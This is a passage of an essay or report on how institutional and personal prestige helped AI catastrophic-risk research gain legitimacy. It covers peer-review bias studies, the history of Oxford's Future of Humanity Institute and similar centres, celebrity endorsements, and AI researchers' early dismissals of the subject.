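*Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of AI reviewers, calls institutional prestige the most consistently documented source of advantage linked to an author's identity, but a large experiment found hardly any such advantage. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate a research abstract. Scientists in the same field read the same abstract, but its listed author came from a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one abroad. Only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those favoured the lower-status university. Across all fields, any effect on the rating was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

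This result contradicts the experiment with the Nobel laureate less than it seems to. A good university's name is a weaker signal than a famous person's, and a short abstract has fewer flaws to overlook than a full paper. The ratings also had no consequences. Because participants had to read the abstract they received, this experiment could not show whether prestige affects what scientists choose to read.

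Experiments on real decisions have given mixed results, from which Boudreau concludes that knowing the author changes reviewers' behaviour, but not always in the expected direction. The *American Economic Review* once assigned about 1,500 submissions to review with or without the authors' names. It accepted 14.1 percent of the papers with names and 10.6 percent of those without. However, authors from the five most prestigious departments did about equally well either way, and the differences were largest for authors from the departments below them and from outside American universities. At the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers who could not see the names were less likely to recommend rejection.

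Comparisons between conferences are harder still to interpret. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that newcomers have a smaller share of the papers at computer science conferences where reviewers see authors' names. But Frachtenberg and McConville (2022), in *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, showed how much such results depend on the measure of prestige. Across 56 computer systems conferences, a paper's most prolific author had more past publications, on average, where reviewers saw names than where they didn't (272 against 231), which looks like bias towards established authors. The difference reversed when they used the h-index, which also takes citations into account.

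The most relevant evidence for AI comes from ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Its reviewers do not see authors' names, but many authors post their papers online beforehand, so reviewers can look them up. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined papers with scores near the line between acceptance and rejection. Among papers with equal scores, the conference accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when an online version revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none did.

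Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found a similar pattern in more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Papers from more prestigious institutions received higher ratings even when reviewers could not find out who wrote them, perhaps because the papers were better. When reviewers could find out, the gap between the least and most prestigious institutions was wider by 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. This difference is small, and authors who post their papers early may differ in other ways. But reputation had its largest effect on borderline papers, where a small change can decide the outcome.

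The evidence is consistent with a large effect for very famous people and a small one for well-known universities. But all these studies concern a paper's own authors, and much of the prestige behind AI catastrophic risk came from people who endorsed ideas that others had developed. The effect of an endorsement could well be different, because an endorser has less at stake than an author and may know less about the subject.

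### When it is reasonable to defer

Trusting a famous source is not always a mistake. If eminent scientists have usually been right, their support is evidence, and someone who cannot check a claim would be foolish to ignore it. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which they should change their mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the reader gives the claim before hearing of the endorsement, and the posterior odds are those they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a scientist signs every petition, the ratio is 1, and their signature should not change the reader's odds, however famous they are. The same is true of a laureate who has no better way than anyone else of telling whether this particular claim is true.

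Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. An expert endorses it, and that expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 99, a chance of about 2 percent.

Suppose ten such experts endorse the claim after studying it separately. Each one doubles the odds, so together they multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds are then 1,024 to 99, and the reader should think the claim about 91 percent likely.

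If nine of the ten experts are only repeating the first, they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should stay at 2 percent. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. If each of the nine checked the first expert's argument a little, and so added a ratio of 1.1, the ten together would multiply the odds by 2 × 1.1⁹, or about 4.7, bringing the reader to about 4.5 percent. The weight of a list of signatures, such as the one on the 2023 extinction statement, therefore depends heavily on how many signers reached their view separately.

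Someone whose estimate of a claim's probability rises from 1 percent to 4.5 percent will still not believe it. But if the claim is about a possible catastrophe, the increase may be enough to make the question worth studying. Endorsements can therefore reasonably do more to make a subject legitimate to study than to make its claims credible.

It is difficult to tell whether reviewers use prestige as a reasonable guide to quality or simply favour famous people. Boudreau thinks that existing experiments on hiding authors' names cannot separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues instead looked at how papers fared after the conference's decisions. If the conference had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, their papers should have done better afterwards than those of more prestigious authors, for example in citations, among both accepted and rejected papers. In 27 tests they found no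 reliable sign of this. The result is consistent with decision-makers using prestige as a fairly accurate guide to quality, but it does not prove that they treated everyone equally.

When reviewers defer to an author's reputation, their reviews are less useful to editors, even if the reputation is a good guide to quality. An editor asks for a review to get a separate opinion of the work. If the author's name swayed the reviewer, an editor who also knows the name learns less from the review than it might appear. A reader who then sees a famous author, favourable reviews and a respected journal may count three pieces of evidence for the claim, when all of them rest largely on the author's reputation.

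## A base in an elite university: Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

Universities assess people before appointing them and then let them publish what they like, so a university's name often appears on claims that nobody there has checked. The name is evidence that the author is competent, but hardly any evidence that a particular claim is true.

Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. It was the first institute of its kind in the world, and Oxford gave it a lot but also made demands in return. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), a former member of the institute, collects newspaper headlines that attribute warnings to an "Oxford boffin" or an "Oxford prof".

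### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he heard that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and he made his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Without Martin the institute might never have opened. According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and FHI had none of these.

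In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was paying for a project on improving mental abilities. AI risk already worried its members but was not yet central to their academic research. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they felt obliged to write papers that were "academically legible", or recognisable to other academics as proper research. Faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the group produced 40 journal papers, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of its output may have been written more to satisfy the grants than to pursue the institute's own questions.

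In return, Oxford gave these people somewhere to work on subjects that attracted "sneers of derision" elsewhere. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". Some of this protection extended to people with no academic standing. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and later wrote a chapter with Bostrom for a Cambridge University Press handbook. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) treats their co-authorship as a symbol of Yudkowsky's ideas entering academia. Yudkowsky appears to have benefited from Bostrom's prestige, though nobody knows whether the editors would have refused the chapter under Yudkowsky's name alone.

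FHI's turn to AI began with a book on existential risks in general, which Bostrom started writing in 2009. The chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 it added a team on AI governance, which studies how societies should manage the technology, and this became its largest team.

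Sandberg's figures for the main sources of income show how late the large sums came.

| Source of money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School's technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
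| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant alone was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in FHI's first decade. FHI grew to about 40 staff, and the British parliament invited at least eight of its researchers to speak. Oxford's name presumably helped FHI get these invitations and recruit people such as a Yale law graduate who began as an unpaid intern doing office chores. But FHI had Oxford's name for about ten years before the large grants arrived, so the name alone was not enough to attract them.

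### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. Much of the £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, stayed unspent. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape its restrictions. In his resignation letter that August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before relations with the university.

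In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. Bostrom, then 23, had written in it that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. He published the email himself with an apology that some of his staff disliked. Oxford suspended him. After an inquiry, it told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

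The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have caused it. It could have influenced the decision to close, but Bostrom told Ough that the university had denied this when he asked.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. In public, the university said only that it regularly reviews how to organise its research, and that FHI had made an important contribution to an emerging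 field.

Former staff also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough's examples are petty. Staff used the wrong email program, travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty to pay for a guest's SIM card. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, made the far more serious charge to Ough that a good part of the research was poor and might even have harmed the understanding of global risk.

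Most of this testimony comes from one side. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the faculty had not publicly explained the freeze when FHI closed, according to a report copied by Longterm Wiki. But within four months Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Whatever the philosophers disliked about FHI, they did not object to studying the future of AI. The new lab's stated concern, however, was human flourishing rather than catastrophe.

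### Journal papers and "cool ideas"

Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, thought the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". One such idea was the information hazard, true information that could do harm if it spread. People in government or industry can use the concept even if no leading philosophy journal publishes it. But a philosophy faculty's reputation depends on what other philosophers read and cite, so a concept that spreads mainly outside philosophy does little for that reputation.

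Donors' money widened the gap because it came with fewer obligations. When FHI depended on academic grants, it had to produce papers that academics respected. In 2019 FHI staff listed possible threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. One person suggested that too much of the research ended up in private documents, where it could have little influence. This suggestion got 10 votes, and the most popular one got 15. Ough notes that the list itself also seems to have stayed in a private document and had little influence.

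The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in the same faculty in 2018, kept closer to ordinary academic practice. A later director, Vivalt, recalls in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, built up a community of academics in philosophy and economics. GPI lists papers in established journals and says that its trainee economists went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published both Elliott Thornley's work on the problem of designing AI systems that let people switch them off and David Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis. Both men worked at GPI, and the subject has a good claim to legitimacy when one institute employs people on both sides of it and one journal publishes them.

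A former FHI employee recalled that GPI kept recruiting after FHI no longer could, although the two shared a faculty, offices and some donors. If so, the faculty was restricting FHI in particular, not a research subject or a type of donor. GPI's conventional papers may have kept it on better terms with the faculty, but it too closed, at the end of July 2025, after seven years compared with FHI's nineteen. GPI's account of the closure gives no reason.

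### Cambridge's centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in Cambridge in 2012, had influential supporters inside the university from the start. According to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on Kris Yotam's wiki, its founders were Huw Price, who held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy; the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Rees could help found the centre despite his doubts about the singularity, because it studies extinction-level threats from technology in general, including AI.

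Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped to set up the Cambridge centre and became its first executive director. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists projects on extreme technological risk and the global environment. It also lists John Burden among the researchers, so his history of the field is partly an insider's account.

The centre is still open. It is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and its director is S. M. Amadae, according to the institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae*. Its founders' senior posts, its broader subject and its place inside a larger institute may all have helped it avoid the kind of dispute that ended FHI, but this is a guess, since there is only one centre to compare it with.

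### Berkeley, and the choice between philosophy and computer science

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy supported its launch with about $5.6 million over five years, partly to give the subject the legitimacy it lacked. The foundation said an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it and work on it. Holden Karnofsky, later the foundation's co-chief executive, wrote that focusing on AI risk brought little status or money at the time, according to a July 2023 report in the Anchorage Daily News.

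Philosophy was a natural first home for research on AI catastrophic risk because in 2005 there was no advanced AI system to experiment on, and philosophers are used to publishing arguments about hypothetical cases. But a base in an Oxford philosophy faculty gave FHI little credibility with the people who built AI. Sandberg reports that practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and FHI's researchers responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. FHI also found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

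Doctoral students at a centre in a computer science department can earn degrees in computer science and take the study of AI catastrophic risk with them to posts in other computer science departments. This advantage does not depend on the university's prestige. Morgan and colleagues found that several topics had spread through such moves. FHI could only pay for doctoral students in other parts of Oxford, as it did from 2018. Dozens of its alumni went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, where they could influence how people build and regulate AI but could not supervise future academics.

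Still, Berkeley's centre alone did not make the subject respectable. David Krueger recalls that most academics dismissed the field as fringe until quite recently, a period that includes several years when the centre was already open. In 2023 a Stanford student complained to the Anchorage Daily News that his university lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty worked on alignment. Berkeley's example had been slow to spread even to Stanford, which is less than an hour's drive away and has one of the world's leading computer science departments.

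### Student groups at elite universities

Funders also supported students directly. In the year and a half before July 2023, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. Many of their student leaders held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, which paid up to $80,000 a year plus as much as $100,000 for the group's expenses. Open Philanthropy also gave two Stanford academics, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, more than $1.5 million for an initiative on existential risk. The Anchorage Daily News put the foundation's total spending on training people to prevent an AI catastrophe at nearly half a billion dollars.

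With this approach, a group could use a university's prestige without winning over its professors. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI alignment group in 2022, wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to guard against what he called "reputational hazards". The group's student-led seminar counted for course credit, and an outsider could easily have taken this as a sign that Stanford's computer scientists accepted the subject.

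Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation. She and other AI ethicists argued that it drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Edwards had accepted the foundation's money, but he objected that authors in the movement revised their work in response to comments on online forums and skipped expert review. He called this an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

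Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism also deserved a robust response, and that both kinds of harm arise when AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had concentrated on the theoretical risks partly because other people neglected them as speculative. That is a reasonable answer to Gebru if the foundation's money did not displace other work. It does not answer Edwards's objection, because a neglected subject needs outside criticism at least as much as a popular one.

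Edwards had softened by 2023. He still thought climate change was a bigger threat, but he now believed there should be room to think about AI safety. Although he had been around the students and the grants for some time, he attributed the change to ChatGPT and the rapid release of new models. By then, Stanford's computer science department was planning an alignment course taught by a postdoctoral fellow, which Edwards described as "a regular Stanford class".

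### How far the prestige travelled

During the freeze, FHI's staff discussed leaving Oxford, but they valued the association too much to go and doubted that they could take the university's prestige with them. The association helped them less within Oxford. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" the institute, so FHI probably had the most prestige among people who knew Oxford only from a distance.

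MIRI is a rough comparison because it worked on much the same problem without a university affiliation. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, compared with MIRI's $14.7 million. Donors who already believed in the subject evidently did not require a prestigious university affiliation. It probably mattered more to people who knew little about AI risk and had to decide quickly whom to take seriously, such as newspaper editors, academic publishers and members of parliament.

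A base in an elite university could also provoke hostility. Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) blamed the movement on elite arrogance and naivety, and described FHI's name as grandiose even by Oxford's standards.

AI risk gained some prestige from Oxford, most likely before 2014, when few other respectable institutions studied it. The governance team of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left Oxford in 2021 and became one of the leading organisations in its field without the university's name. FHI wrote in its closing statement that topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department were now worked on in AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres. Much of that spread came after AI had begun to improve quickly, so it was not all due to Oxford. The 2023 scandal over Bostrom's email did not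 spread as far. Stanford's student group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence* after Mukobi read the email, but it went on teaching AI safety.

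## Endorsement by eminent scientists from other fields

Stephen Hawking, who became famous for his work on black holes, warned about AI in 2014. His warnings carried borrowed prestige, which is standing earned in one place or field that supports a claim in another. Relevant expertise is knowledge that makes a person more likely than other intelligent people to be right about the claim at hand. Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of whether people could control an intelligent machine.

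A scientist's endorsement should count for more when their achievements bear on the claim than when they only suggest good judgement in general. General judgement still has some value, since a great physicist is probably quicker than most people to spot a bad argument. If a reader thinks a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true, an AI expert's endorsement might raise that estimate to about 2 percent, while Stephen Hawking's might raise it only to about 1.2 percent.

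The test is harder to apply to AI catastrophic risk because the claim has several parts, and different people can judge each of them:

- Machines more capable than people are physically possible. Physicists can judge this.
- Engineers could build such machines soon enough to matter. This takes knowledge of computer hardware and of AI research.
- The machines might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction. AI researchers are the likeliest experts, though the argument is partly philosophical.
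- The danger deserves study now. This is a question of priorities, and experience with other dangerous technologies helps.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 20,000-word essay in *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and might replace humanity, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

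Joy's professional standing made his essay news. Markoff (2000) noted that such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, while Joy was a leading computer researcher who had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology.

Joy's expertise covered part of the claim. He had helped design three families of microprocessors, so he was well placed to say how fast chips might improve. He expected the machines of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is what 30 years of doubling every 18 months would give (2²⁰ is about 1.05 million). But a faster computer is not necessarily an intelligent one, and on intelligence he relied on the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Joy wrote that he had regarded sentient robots as science fiction until he heard a strong argument for them from Kurzweil,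 whom he respected, so prestige had apparently influenced Joy too.

The essay also quoted a passage about human dependence on machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy had found it in Kurzweil's book, which names the author only on the next page. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, but his critics used its source against him. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on that one quotation.

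Other technologists were mostly unmoved. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightened them. The essay caused a public argument, but no research programme on AI risk can be confidently traced to it.

Martin Rees did treat Joy with respect. A hostile review of Rees's 2003 book at Fourmilab (2003), a personal website, complained that Rees called Kurzweil a "guru" but introduced Joy as a co-founder of Sun and the inventor of the programming language Java. The reviewer thought the Java credit was exaggerated, since James Gosling had done most of the design. Rees was thus more polite to Joy than to Kurzweil, even though much of Joy's material on robots came from Kurzweil.

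### Martin Rees's change of view

Rees had given talks on scientific responsibility and arms control for many years before he wrote *Our Final Century*, according to Vision's *Our Fragile Future*. That background helped him judge whether dangerous technologies in general deserved more attention, but neither it nor his work in cosmology gave him much basis for predicting when AI would match people. He mocked predictions of the singularity in *Our Final Century*, yet nine years later he helped to found the Cambridge centre.

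The two positions are compatible, though the change looks like a conversion. Someone can find Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, ridiculous and still want a few people to study what very capable machines might do. Rees (2014) opened a later essay on global risks with H. G. Wells's 1902 remark that nobody could show why certain things should not end the human story. That argument requires only that such an end be possible. Rees's willingness to put his name to the subject changed more clearly. By 2012 AI had improved and some of the people worried about it were professors, and either fact could have made the association easier for him.

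### The 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre, according to Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014). In spring 2014 they and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote an article for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*. The four used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue that readers should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last.

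The physicists wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, a step of the argument that was within their expertise. They cited the mathematician I. J. Good for the idea that such a machine could repeatedly improve itself. Their complaint that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem did not depend on physics.

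The four signatures did not represent independent opinions, because Tegmark had "rallied" Hawking and the others, as Naff puts it in *COSMIC QUEST*. The authors also had a stake in the institutes they praised, including the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark co-founded the latter, and Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board, according to the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*. The biographical notes under the article listed posts, prizes and books, but not these connections.

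The headline named only Hawking. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* went further. It put Siri in its title, although the original article had mentioned Siri only as a minor sign of what was coming, and it opened with whether Hawking had enjoyed the film. Merton's laureates had described attention going to the best-known name in the same way on joint papers. Russell, the only AI researcher among the four, may have supplied the line the press liked best. His 1994 textbook included a section called "What if we do succeed?", and he described success in AI as "the biggest event in human history" in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

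In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The interview also covered the predictive software he used to communicate (World Economic Forum, 2014). He briefly gave the self-improvement argument but offered no new evidence.

### The praise for *Superintelligence*

Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman all admired Bostrom's book, which came out the same year. Ough recounts that Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit reportedly thought it an important work.

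Gates had run a software company and Musk had put money into AI research, so both knew more about the industry than Hawking did, but neither had done research that could show whether Bostrom was right about how a superintelligent machine would behave. Scholarly responses took longer to appear. Brundage (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, which the journal *Futures* received in September 2014 and published the following August. By then Musk had funded a grant programme on beneficial AI, announced alongside an open letter from researchers, and about 300 research groups had applied.

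Those applications are the most concrete result of any of these endorsements, but Musk's money prompted them at least as much as his fame did. A scientist may apply for a grant without caring what the donor has said about a book. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for AI safety and adds that his enthusiasm later became a reputational hazard for Bostrom's institute.

### Whether the outsiders helped

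David Krueger was a master's student in deep learning at Montreal when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. He recalls that when he first mentioned AI takeover over drinks, his labmates had looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed hardly to have thought about the question. The press then spread a simplified version of the book's argument, which annoyed nearly every AI researcher he knew. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. His supervisor Yoshua Bengio, who was dismissive at the time, started an exchange on the group's mailing list that drew 66 replies.

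If Krueger is right, the outsiders helped because they irritated researchers, who would have ignored a philosopher but could not ignore journalists asking about Hawking. But this is one person's memory of one laboratory, written about a decade later by someone who already believed in the danger. The length of the email exchange shows that people argued, but they might have done so without the publicity.

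A public debate that November partly fits his account. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier compared the economic effect of belief in AI to that of religion, in which people who think they are serving a deity are really serving an elite. Eighteen people responded on the website Edge, including Myhrvold, who had dismissed Joy's warning in 2000. Few of them were AI researchers, so the publicity brought in many more outsiders. Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were the clearest exceptions.

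These endorsements also made the debate worse. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI described the Edge.org discussion as partly a reply to much-repeated comments by Musk and Hawking, and suspected that some participants had not had time to read Bostrom's book. MIRI was defending its own position, but the complaint is plausible, because people who learn of an argument from a celebrity's one-line summary tend to respond to the summary.

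Some experts questioned the celebrities' motives. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, likened the fears of Musk and Hawking to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes this as an accusation of Luddism and replies that Hawking was familiar with scientific reasoning. That is true, but it defends only Hawking's general judgement. Russell's stronger reply was a list of people with clear expertise in computing who had raised similar concerns, including Alan Turing and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

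The subject's link with science fiction predated the outsiders' endorsements, however. In February 2014, before the newspaper article and the book, Russell described the subject's poor reputation to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records that the idea had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Experts already saw such warnings as technophobic attacks on their field. Hawking and Musk may have strengthened both associations, but nobody measured researchers' attitudes closely enough before and after they spoke out to show it.

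### Relevance against fame

Newspapers and their readers evidently responded more to fame than to relevant expertise. Russell had that expertise and had raised the question in the field's standard textbook, but this did not make the subject respectable in the 1990s. Late in that decade he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and concluded from it that most of his colleagues were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. Krueger recalls that even around 2014, Russell's public warnings drew less attention than Bostrom's book.

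People deciding whether to spend money on the problem needed more than a famous supporter could supply. GiveWell's staff interviewed Russell, and their notes end with four more people to consult, three computer scientists and Bostrom, none of them a physicist. Russell told them that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for research, and that American government funders were unlikely to pay for work without one.

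Russell's expertise made him harder for AI researchers to dismiss, but it did not win him the argument. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports his contribution to the Edge debate, where he wrote that the case for concern needed no proof, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That is a low standard, and one for legitimacy rather than credibility. Five years later he still complained that well-known colleagues were in denial, which he blamed mainly on tribalism. This is his own account of his reception, and he chose to quote his colleagues' weakest arguments.

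Some later commentators explicitly preferred Russell because he worked in AI. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) considered his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, better proof than *Superintelligence* that top scientists took AI safety seriously, because it was more recent and its author was "a more domain-relevant expert". Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) saw no particular reason to give much credence to the views of Hawking and Musk, since neither was an AI expert, but discussed Russell's at length.

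The comparison is imperfect because Russell's book appeared five years after Bostrom's, when AI could do much more, and made a more modest claim that did not depend on a sudden jump in capability. The Slate Star Codex reviewer was also a sympathetic reader, and his blog appears in the book's index. He imagined his mother agreeing with most of the book because a famous professor had written it. She would be trusting Russell much as other readers had trusted Hawking, although Russell's fame came from work on AI.

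## Refusal by leading AI researchers and their institutions

The colleagues Russell accused of denial included some of the most respected people in AI. Unlike Hawking, they had directly relevant expertise, but for decades most of them argued against the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk or stayed out of the debate. Their support would have made others more likely to believe the claim.

An expert can refuse to take up AI catastrophic risk by giving reasons to doubt it, saying it is too early to discuss, ridiculing the people who raise it, or saying nothing. Only the reasons are much use to someone trying to judge the danger. Saying it is too early leaves open whether the danger is real, and experts who say so should give some idea of when the time will be right. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because a silent expert may disagree, be busy, or never have thought about the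 question.

### The Villa Serbelloni meeting, 1972

In June 1972 nine men from AI research and the computer industry, together with a Scottish banker, spent five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Donald Michie, who directed Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, organised the meeting with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told the group that it was "too early to speculate". Powell (2023) argues that such claims were disingenuous in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, an archival history.

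In a questionnaire, Michie asked the group when machines would match adult humans, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". The participants listed dangers such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, giving tools to "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in AI. Their background papers included I. J. Good's essay on ultraintelligent machines, which Hawking and his co-authors drew on in 2014. Yet the conclusion they all signed was that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it committed nobody to further work.

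Powell suggests that money was one motive. The mathematician James Lighthill was about to publish a government-backed report that would steer British funding away from research like Michie's, and Michie knew it was coming. He had first proposed a meeting on the "social responsibility" of AI researchers that would deal only with threats. By the time it was held, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included benefits. The other motive was faith in the technology. McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so he thought waiting would make the problem easier.

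The evidence is stronger for the contradiction than for the financial motive. Most of the ten worked outside Britain, though Powell notes that money for basic research was drying up in the United States too. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill's report and was also the keenest to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the money or the participants.

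"Too early" was a reasonable judgement about the technology. Researchers later largely abandoned the methods of 1972 in favour of neural networks, so work on controlling the programs of the day might have been of little use. But the group did not say what would have to happen before it was time to act.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for the field, took up the question 36 years later. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of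 genetic engineering.

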